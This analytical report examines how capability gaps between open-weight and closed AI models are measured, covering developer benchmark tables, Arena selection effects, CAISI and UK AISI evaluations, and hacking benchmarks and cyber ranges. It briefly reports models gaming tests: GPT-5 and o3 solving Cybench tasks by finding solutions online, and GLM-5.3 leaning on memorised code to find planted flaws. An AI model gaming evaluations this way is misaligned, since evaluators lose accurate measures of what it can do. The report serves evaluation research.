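Even scores in the same row can be based on different questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, GLM-5.2's score covers only the questions without images, whereas the scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cover the full set, as Z.ai notes in a footnote. Z.ai does not explain a smaller inconsistency in GLM-5.1's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is 63.5 per cent in the card but 62.0 in *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, the company's code repository.

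Z.ai published no results on hacking or safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, so the omission matters more than a missing mathematics score would. (CAISI also measured GLM-5.2 well below Opus 4.6 on its private software test.)

### A test that outsiders cannot repeat

When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it claimed that the model matches or approaches the strongest closed models. The company's main example is Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent, compared with 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

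An outside score seemed to confirm this on launch day. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points that day, three behind Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra. But in the firm's ranking four days later, K3.1 Pro had 46 points, while Opus 5.5 still had 58. It is unclear why the score fell, so launch-week figures are worth checking against the current ranking before quoting them.

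The announcement also covers hacking, which is unusual. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent.

Whether that is a large cut depends on the measure. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the removal erased only about a sixth of the model's improvement over Kimi K3, and an attacker can usually try a task more than once.

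Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders can't see how hard the tasks are or repeat the measurement. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the test as measuring the ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). A company wants a high score on most tests, but after removing dangerous material it wants a low one, which weak elicitation would produce. A score of 81 per cent doesn't show that the model is poor at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three simulated networks, it performed about as well as a restricted closed model from June.

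### How a closed developer compares

Closed developers make the same kinds of choices. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (May 2025) compares Claude Opus 4 with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 scored 72.5 per cent and o3 scored 69.1. According to a footnote, Anthropic's score covers all 500 problems while OpenAI's covers 477. On the full set, o3 would have scored 65.9 per cent if it had failed the other 23 problems and 70.5 if it had solved them all, so Opus 4's lead was between 2 and nearly 7 points.

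Anthropic also gave its own models a second, higher score. It sampled several solutions in parallel, threw out those that broke the project's visible tests and used an internal model to pick the best of the rest. That raised Opus 4's score to 79.4 per cent. The outside rivals had no such second score, and it changed the order on one test, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Opus 4 scored 75.5 per cent normally and 90.0 with parallel attempts, while o3 scored 88.9. Anthropic labelled both figures, but the comparison that put Opus 4 first was not at equal effort.

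When OpenAI presented GPT-5 to software developers in August 2025, the company compared it only with its own earlier models. This avoids treating rivals unfairly, but readers have to use other companies' tables to compare GPT-5 with rival models.

### Publishing the best of many versions

Developers can also select results before a model has a public score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) analyzed about two million votes on 243 models from the Arena leaderboard and found that a handful of developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

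This raises scores even if no version is better than the others. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each rating by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. That is a substantial error on a leaderboard where 49 points separated the best closed and open-weight models in March 2026.

Access to data was also unequal. The study estimates that Google received 19.2 per cent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. In its discussion of the study, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes that Arena showed closed models to voters more often and removed fewer of them. Singh and colleagues also trained a small model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena's prompts, the model won 23.5 per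 cent of comparisons when trained without Arena data and 49.9 per cent when Arena data made up 70 per cent of the mixture. The study's much-quoted "112 per cent" gain is the relative increase between these two win rates, which differ by about 26 percentage points.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena. Arena's operators disputed the findings, arguing that a company is not treated unfairly if a rival chooses to submit more versions. Even so, picking the highest of many noisy ratings overstates a model's performance on average. This effect doesn't consistently favour open or closed models. Unequal access to data mostly helped closed developers, but Meta, the heaviest user of private testing, published its weights.

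### Why self-reports are still worth reading

For days or weeks after a release, there may be little evidence besides the developer's own results. Developers also run tests that few outsiders can afford. Some of FrontierSWE's projects take dozens of hours, and DeepSeek's formal proof tests allowed up to 500 tool calls per problem.

The developer also knows how to get good results from its model. CAISI used Z.ai's prompt when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and found scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. An evaluator who had not read the model card would have underestimated the model, and might have accused the developer of exaggerating.

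Developers seem to report individual scores mostly honestly. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result for V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, and Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 on that test and on AIME 2026. Both are short question-and-answer tests, the easiest kind to reproduce, so these matches are weaker evidence that reported scores on long coding tasks are accurate. Still, in the cases above, the choice of tests, rivals and settings seems a much bigger problem than false scores. It is therefore reasonable to believe that a model can reach the score its developer reports, but to doubt that the developer's full table shows the gap fairly.

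### What a claim of parity needs

A reader can check such a claim only if the report contains enough to rebuild the comparison:

| What the report should contain | What it allows a reader to check |
|---|---|
| Exact version, effort setting and release date of every model, with a reason for leaving out any newer rival | Whether the comparators were the frontier on that date |
| Every test the developer ran, preferably from a list fixed in advance | Whether the published tests are only the favourable ones |
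| Who produced each score and when, with a source for copied scores | Whether one row mixes different experiments |
| Prompt, scaffold, tools, and token and time limits for all models | Whether the developer's own model had an advantage |
| Number of tasks, attempts per task, the rule for combining attempts, and standard errors | Whether the difference could be chance |
| For an unpublished test, sample tasks, the scoring rule and an outside group with access | Whether the test measures what its name suggests |
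| The numerical precision of the weights and the service that ran them | Whether users will get the model that the developer tested |
| Results on hacking, biology and safeguards, or a statement that the developer has none | Whether parity extends to the most dangerous abilities |

Ideally, a report would give two scores for each model, one in a common scaffold and one in the best set-up found for it. The first compares the models themselves more fairly, and the second is closer to what a determined user could get. If the two scores put different models ahead, as GLM-5.2's Terminal-Bench results do, neither should be the headline result.

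The report should also define parity, for instance as a difference of no more than 3 points. A small test will often miss a large difference, so failing to find one doesn't establish parity. If two models each score 80 per cent on 100 tasks, with one attempt per task and independent errors, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 11 points behind to 11 points ahead. Narrowing it to 3 points either way would take about 1,400 tasks. Comparing the models task by task reduces that number if they tend to fail on the same tasks, so a developer claiming parity should publish the result of every attempt.

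## US and UK government evaluations

A government evaluator can supply much of what developers' tables leave out, because it has no model to sell and can run every model the same way. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published four comparisons of general ability between September 2025 and July 2026, all about Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and to assess the state of international competition in AI.

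| Published | Models tested | American comparators | Subjects | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Hacking, software, science and knowledge, mathematics | Behind on almost every test; no lag in months |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | The same four | Best Chinese model so far, but below the leading American ones; no lag in months |
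| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | The same four, plus abstract reasoning | Similar to GPT-5; about eight months behind |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview | The original four | Similar to GPT-5.2 of December 2025; no lag in months |

### The first two evaluations

In September 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three, on almost every test. The lead was largest in software and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

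CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released on 6 November. The table it published in December also lists the older models, so it shows the main scores, in per cent, from both evaluations. MMLU-Pro and MMMLU are broad tests of knowledge, and MMMLU covers many languages.

| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | K2 Thinking | V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
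| Hacking | Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| Knowledge | MMMLU | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Science | GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

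K2 Thinking beat V3.1 on seven of these tests and tied on the other, an improvement that CAISI called modest. K2 Thinking and Opus 4 both average 73 per cent, and Anthropic had released Opus 4 about six months earlier. That gives a crude estimate of a six-month lag, though CAISI gave no figure in months. The two models had different strengths, with K2 Thinking 18 points ahead on OTIS-AIME and 16 points behind on CVE-Bench.

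The American lead in CAISI's September report came from closed models, and its size varied by test. GPT-5 led DeepSeek's V3.1 by 34 points on Cybench but by less than one point on MMLU-Pro. OpenAI's gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the comparison, scored lower than V3.1 on six of the eight tests. These results support a narrower claim than the one made by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI. He said the report made it clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's announcement, which carried his statement, also described DeepSeek as a leading developer.

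Tom's Hardware (2025) pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's V3.2, which came out the same week. Such gaps are hard to avoid because careful evaluation takes time, but this one is another reason to read the result as applying to particular models, not to a country.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight months

The evaluation of V4 Pro in May 2026 was the first of the four to include a figure for the lag. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects. In the item response model that produces the overall estimate, it weighted the subjects equally and split each subject's weight equally among its tests. ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, and the one set of hacking puzzles therefore each carry a fifth of the nine tests' total weight, while each of the three mathematics tests carries a fifteenth.

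Two of the nine tests are not public. CAISI built PortBench itself, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used. The foundation calls that version "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the questions.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers, with the settings DeepSeek recommends and the maximum amount of reasoning. This avoids the doubts about outside hosts that affect many private tests, and it means that DeepSeek never received the questions. On the long tasks, every model worked in the same simple scaffold with a fixed budget of "weighted tokens", which was one million for PortBench and the hacking puzzles and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. The formula, which CAISI spells out in its report on GLM-5.2, is:

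weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is usually much larger than unique input because the scaffold resends the earlier conversation to the model at every step. If a model writes 400,000 tokens and reads 1 million unique tokens, and repetition brings its total input to 15 million, it has used 400,000 + 230,000 + 300,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, almost the PortBench limit. Giving every model the same budget is a reasonable way to define a fair test, but it disadvantages models that reason at great length.

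Overall, CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own results as putting the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's ability scale, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and V4 Pro scores 800, which gives Opus 4.6 about three times the odds of success on a given task. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, scores 749, and its margin of error overlaps with V4 Pro's.

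### PortBench and the other decisive tests

In PortBench, the model receives the source code of a command-line tool (a program run by typing commands) and has to rewrite the tool in another programming language so that it behaves the same way. The score is the highest percentage of hidden test cases that the new version passes.

This is a sensible design for a private test. The original program defines the correct behaviour, so no person or AI model has to judge the answer, and partial credit shows differences between models that rarely complete the task. V4 Pro scored 44 per cent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

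CAISI has published few other details, though it said in May that it planned to release an in-depth description. Neither evaluation gives the number of programs in the test, but V4 Pro's standard error of 5.4 points implies at most about 85, if CAISI calculated it in the usual way from independent tasks. This is because scores between 0 and 100 that average 44 can't have a standard deviation much above 50.

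PortBench also separates American models in ways that a general measure of software skill might not. In CAISI's July results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent on PortBench, almost the same as Opus 4.6 in May, although its score on SWE-Bench Verified was 8 points higher. GPT-5.5 scored 17 points higher than Opus 4.8 on PortBench but 6 points lower on SWE-Bench Verified. Porting programs seems to be a fairly specific skill, so a low PortBench score is weaker evidence about software work in general than the size of the difference suggests.

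Three of CAISI's nine tests, PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles, largely account for its disagreement with DeepSeek. These three carry half of the total weight, and on them V4 Pro averages 41 per cent and Opus 4.6 averages 56. On the other six, V4 Pro averages 88 per cent and Opus 4.6 averages 87, so the two models are about level, much as they are in DeepSeek's scores.

A comparison with GPT-5 points the same way. CAISI's tables give scores for both GPT-5 and V4 Pro on four tests, and V4 Pro is ahead on all of them:

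| Benchmark | GPT-5, published December 2025 | V4 Pro, published May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92% | 97% |

These differences are approximate because CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations. But if V4 Pro is only about as capable as GPT-5 overall, it must have done worse than GPT-5 on some of the remaining tests. The tables list no GPT-5 scores for those tests, and those are the scores a reader would most need to check the eight-month figure.

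The eight-month estimate could still be right. On four of the six tests where V4 Pro kept up, both it and Opus 4.6 scored 90 per cent or more. Similar scores on tests so close to saturated are weak evidence of similar ability. V4 Pro fell behind on the three decisive tests, which had more room to show a difference. The result is best read as a lag of about eight months if unfamiliar puzzles, hacking and porting programs are given half the weight.

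### GLM-5.2 and later models

CAISI (2026) completed its next assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's from December 2025. CAISI doesn't give a lag in months for general ability, but the two models were released about six months apart.

These are the scores outside hacking, in per cent:

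| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
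| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The scores are weak evidence that the gap shrank from eight months to six between April and June. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are so close on all seven tests that chance could explain each difference, yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which is four months newer. Small advantages on many tests can add up, and GLM-5.2 did better on the hacking puzzles (39 per cent against an estimated 32). But CAISI also dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added a second hacking test, for which it lists no V4 Pro score. Those changes may explain some of the apparent progress.

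CAISI compared GLM-5.2 as people would normally use it with American models at their strongest. It ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form (8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones) because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. It tested the closed American models with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, and Mythos Preview was a restricted model. The comparison is therefore better suited to studying national capability than to helping a buyer choose a model.

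The series continued after July. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026. NIST now calls the centre CAISSI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, covers only hacking and does not estimate general ability.

### How far to trust the results

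Because PortBench is private, DeepSeek can't examine the tasks that V4 Pro failed and determine whether the cause was the model, the scaffold, the token limit or a faulty test case. Faulty tests are a practical concern, since Epoch AI's FrontierMath had many faulty problems. CAISI could address this by letting another trusted evaluator run PortBench. The joint work on Kimi K3 suggests that AISI could do it.

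Another weakness is that V4 Pro's hacking score is partly estimated, and CAISI doesn't say how many of the 285 puzzles the model attempted. Estimating the rest adds uncertainty but doesn't bias the score if the attempted puzzles were typical, whereas the estimate could be well off if they were unusual for V4 Pro, perhaps because they all needed one technique that it lacks. A large error would matter because the puzzles are V4 Pro's only hacking test.

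CAISI's best defence is that it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, so it can't have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. This is an advantage over a developer's table. But it doesn't show that the set was a good one, and CAISI gives no dated public record of the commitment. CAISI's presentation was less neutral than its method. In one chart, it places the tests that DeepSeek reported beside tests from its own set, which it describes in the caption as tests on which V4 Pro lags. That description doesn't fit the mathematics tests, where V4 Pro nearly matched the best American model.

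CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, so a badly configured server is unlikely. But that result is little evidence that the scaffold and token budget suited V4 Pro on the long tasks, where most of its losses were.

CAISI also publishes margins of error, but they cover only part of the uncertainty. If V4 Pro is at GPT-5's level, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month. V4 Pro's margin of 28 points either way therefore equals about half a month of progress. Leaving out PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles would put V4 Pro near Opus 4.6 and cut the lag by five or six months, about ten times the margin that CAISI reports.

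CAISI published evidence that some American models' scores were too high. It reviewed transcripts of its tests and found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by finding the solution online, one in which OpenAI's o3 did, and none for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 tasks, so losing all credit for three of them would have lowered GPT-5's score by only 7.5 points, while its lead over DeepSeek's V3.1 in the December table was more than 30 points.

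#### The political use of the findings

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argued that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also noted that the gap between American and Chinese models widens in CAISI's chart but stays roughly constant in Artificial Analysis' index.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which is a good reason to examine its choices closely, but its findings don't all favor one side. It called GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model in the world at its release, and it said that K2 Thinking showed growing depth in China's AI sector. Bias also isn't needed to explain the disagreement about the trend. Artificial Analysis' index consisted mostly of well-known tests, and Ihle's study of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models are further behind on private tests and have lost ground since early 2025. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese,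 so CAISI's chart is consistent with that finding. If the chart's two trend lines do diverge, however, the lag in months can't be constant, and the estimate of "about eight months" applies only to spring 2026.

American politicians have cited both a large gap, which supports the claim that current policy works, and a small one, which supports the call for new policy. Lutnick presented a large gap as proof of American leadership. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. It lists "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American businesses adopt them and says that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wants. Much of the contradiction arises because Lutnick was talking about the best closed American models and the committee about open-weight ones.

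### The UK estimate

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months in December 2025. AISI had by then studied more than 30 frontier systems, but it based this estimate on other organisations' data. The four-month figure comes from version 2.2 of Artificial Analysis' index, which combined eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and multilingual ability. The eight-month figure comes from METR's time horizons.

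In both cases AISI took each closed model that had led the field and counted the months until an open model matched or passed its score. This counts only completed lags, so it leaves out closed models that were still unmatched in the third quarter of 2025. AISI nevertheless treats the eight months as an upper bound, presumably because METR tests few open models and an untested one might have caught up sooner.

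AISI calls the trailing models "open-source", but few leading models meet its definition of that term, so the estimate is better understood as applying to open-weight models.

UK AISI offers two possible reasons why the two figures differ. Developers behind the frontier may tune their models more heavily to mainstream benchmarks, or open models may struggle more with long tasks that require tools. CAISI's scores for V4 Pro, published five months later, fit the first explanation better. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a famous public test, but by 34 on PortBench, a private one, although both involve long software tasks. It also trailed by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles are short. But it trailed by 39 points on the hacking puzzles, which are also public, so weakness in particular subjects probably plays a part too.

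The top of the UK range equals CAISI's figure for V4 Pro, but neither figure confirms the other because they measure different gaps. AISI compared open models with closed ones up to the third quarter of 2025, while CAISI used a different method to compare Chinese models with American ones in April 2026. AISI also found the trend unclear. The gap narrowed for a year and a half until January 2025, and after that its size depended on the tests. AISI's later estimates concern hacking. It reports a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and says the gap has broadly held since.

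### Claims from China

Public government evaluations of this kind are hard to find outside the United States and Britain. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the best Chinese models had narrowed the gap with their American rivals to around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. The newspaper's figure is not the result of an official test. It is close to the 2.7 per cent that Stanford's AI Index calculated from Arena ratings in March, and it may have the same flaw. Even if the figure is accurate, it could be compatible with the eight-month lag that CAISI found, since V4 Pro was within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test in CAISI's evaluation.

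## Tests of hacking ability

DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to the frontier in mathematics but far behind in hacking, so anyone worried about cyberattacks needs to look at hacking separately, and in more detail than CAISI's puzzles allow. Evaluators mainly use three kinds of test. Short tasks, including puzzles like CAISI's, check one skill at a time. Exploit benchmarks start from a known flaw in real software and measure how much control a model can gain through it. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack, which takes planning and persistence as well as technical skill.

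### Short tasks and a whole network

AISI's July 2026 study used 70 short tasks and a cyber range. It sorted the short tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten.

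The range, called "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI gave each model ten runs and averaged the number of steps it completed.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | "The Last Ones" |
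|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6: 4 months behind | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5: almost 7 months behind |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5: 5 months behind | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5: at least 7 months behind |

The published gap of "four to seven months" therefore gives GLM-5.2's lag on two kinds of test, not a margin of error around one measurement. V4 Pro may well have been more than seven months behind on the cyber range, since Sonnet 4.5 was already seven months old and had never been the best model at hacking.

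AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. The evidence is weak at the hardest level, which has only eight tasks, so the average score can have a standard error of up to about 18 points. The match is much more convincing over all 70 tasks.

AISI based its estimates of a six to ten month lag for 2025 on internal tests. GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months on the range is within that span, so the evidence that the gap has narrowed comes mainly from the short tasks. AISI has not published the separate results from 2025, which would show whether the lag on the range has also shrunk.

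If open-weight models are slightly less reliable, their lag should be longer on the range, because errors compound over its 32 steps. Models can retry a failed step, which weakens this effect. A test of single skills could easily miss such a small difference in reliability.

A range also makes it harder to tell what went wrong. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long plan, and AISI says it can't tell which from the record of steps. Another reason AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the short tasks is that it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

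### What one score can hide

UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model. They used "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. CAISI explains that a model can earn up to 16 milestones for each flaw, from triggering it to running any code the attacker wants. The model's score is the percentage of all available milestones it earns.

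*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent earlier that month, and neither publication explains the difference. K3's score was 42 per cent of the leaders' average, which makes it sound a little less than half as good.

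K3 did not reach the most severe level, the ability to run any code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it on 20 on average. All of K3's 32 per cent came from lesser milestones, which might help an attacker skilled enough to complete the exploit but would be of little use to an unskilled one. For somebody who needs a complete exploit, "42 per cent of the leaders" greatly overstates what K3 could do. K3 might still succeed occasionally, since a model with a true success rate of 7 per cent would fail on all 41 flaws about one time in twenty.

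On the network, by contrast, the average understates what K3 can do. K3 reached step 17 on average, about halfway through the attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine reached about step 15 on average. A defender has more reason to worry about the one complete attack than about the average.

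If K3 has a 10 per cent chance of finishing on each attempt and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65 per cent chance of finishing at least once. The 10 per cent figure is very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

K3's failure on the browser flaws is consistent with its success on the network. Chrome is widely used and many specialists work to protect it, whereas the simulated network's designers planted weaknesses in an order that makes a complete attack possible.

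The lag also depends on which result one uses. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the network, in three of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 then finished it in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Measured by when a model first completed the attack, K3 was only about three months behind. It was further behind on ExploitBench, where it scored far below Mythos Preview's 57 per cent. By the time of the joint test, UK AISI and CAISI had seen the best closed models finish the network in six and seven of ten runs, so these models had also become more reliable.

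The two institutes called their results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests the institutes could run, and K3's place on CAISI's combined hacking scale is based only on ExploitBench.

The Decoder suggests that K3 could be strong in general but weak at hacking because Moonshot may have trained it mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. Nobody outside Moonshot can check this. If this is the reason, the weakness didn't last long, since the company's next model did much better.

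#### Finding flaws and using them

Tests of finding flaws gave a more flattering picture than tests of exploiting them. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June. Z.ai's own results for its next model, GLM-5.3, show the same contrast within one table:

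| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Detecting vulnerabilities | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 54.4% | 78.0% |

These figures come from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, which also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6 per cent on CyberGym. Scores this close may mean that the test is nearly saturated. Epoch AI found that many of the hacking benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to saturated, and that Mythos Preview's large lead in building exploits became clear only on harder tests.

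Memory is another problem for tests that use public software. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Irregular found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs. A model that remembers the original program can more easily notice what has changed. In some of these runs the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already made, so the share that depended on memory is lower. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so it is unclear whether memory narrows the measured gap, but it does make such scores a less reliable guide to performance on unfamiliar code.

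### Hacking compared with the average

The general lag of open-weight models is a poor guide to their lag in hacking, and it can be too long or too short.

In July 2026 CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, but similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Using the overall figure to judge the danger would have made open-weight models seem two months further behind than they were. AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its own short tasks, which makes the four-month figure more credible, although tests on AISI's cyber range showed a longer lag.

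Epoch AI's figures instead show a longer lag in hacking than in general ability. Its estimate of the general lag was four months in May 2026, but in October Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on the institute's hacking index. Part of this difference may come from the dates and models compared, or from the lenient rule used for the general figure. The two institutes' results still show that one can't assume hacking ability spreads faster or more slowly than general ability.

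A shorter lag doesn't mean a smaller difference in ability, either. CAISI's July report gives these hacking scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.2's score relative to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 | 37% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 60% |

On GPQA Diamond and the three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored at least 97 per cent of what Mythos Preview did. So although GLM-5.2's lag was shorter in hacking than overall, hacking was also one of the subjects in which its score was furthest below the best model's. Saturation explains some of this, because the mathematics tests leave little room for scores to differ. Most of the rest is probably due to the jump in closed models' hacking ability in April 2026, which the lag doesn't reflect because it is measured from February's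 Opus 4.6.

Security agencies need the lag to estimate how long they have to prepare, but the score gap is more useful for judging how much better equipped a defender with Mythos Preview would be than an attacker with GLM-5.2.

### A steady lag and a rising level

AISI reported on 8 December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges. The lag was about five months, from Mythos 5's release in June to the release of K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

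Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the results:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Doing Life", a small company network | 3 full attacks in 10 attempts | 2 in 10 |
| A harder version of the same network | 1 full attack | None, but came close |
| "Zero Energy", AISI's hardest range | None | None |

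*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models worked in the same scaffold and that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards. The result is good evidence that the two are broadly similar, but no evidence that K3.1 Pro is better. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The hardest range adds little to the comparison, because two models can both fail to finish it and still differ a great deal in how far they get.

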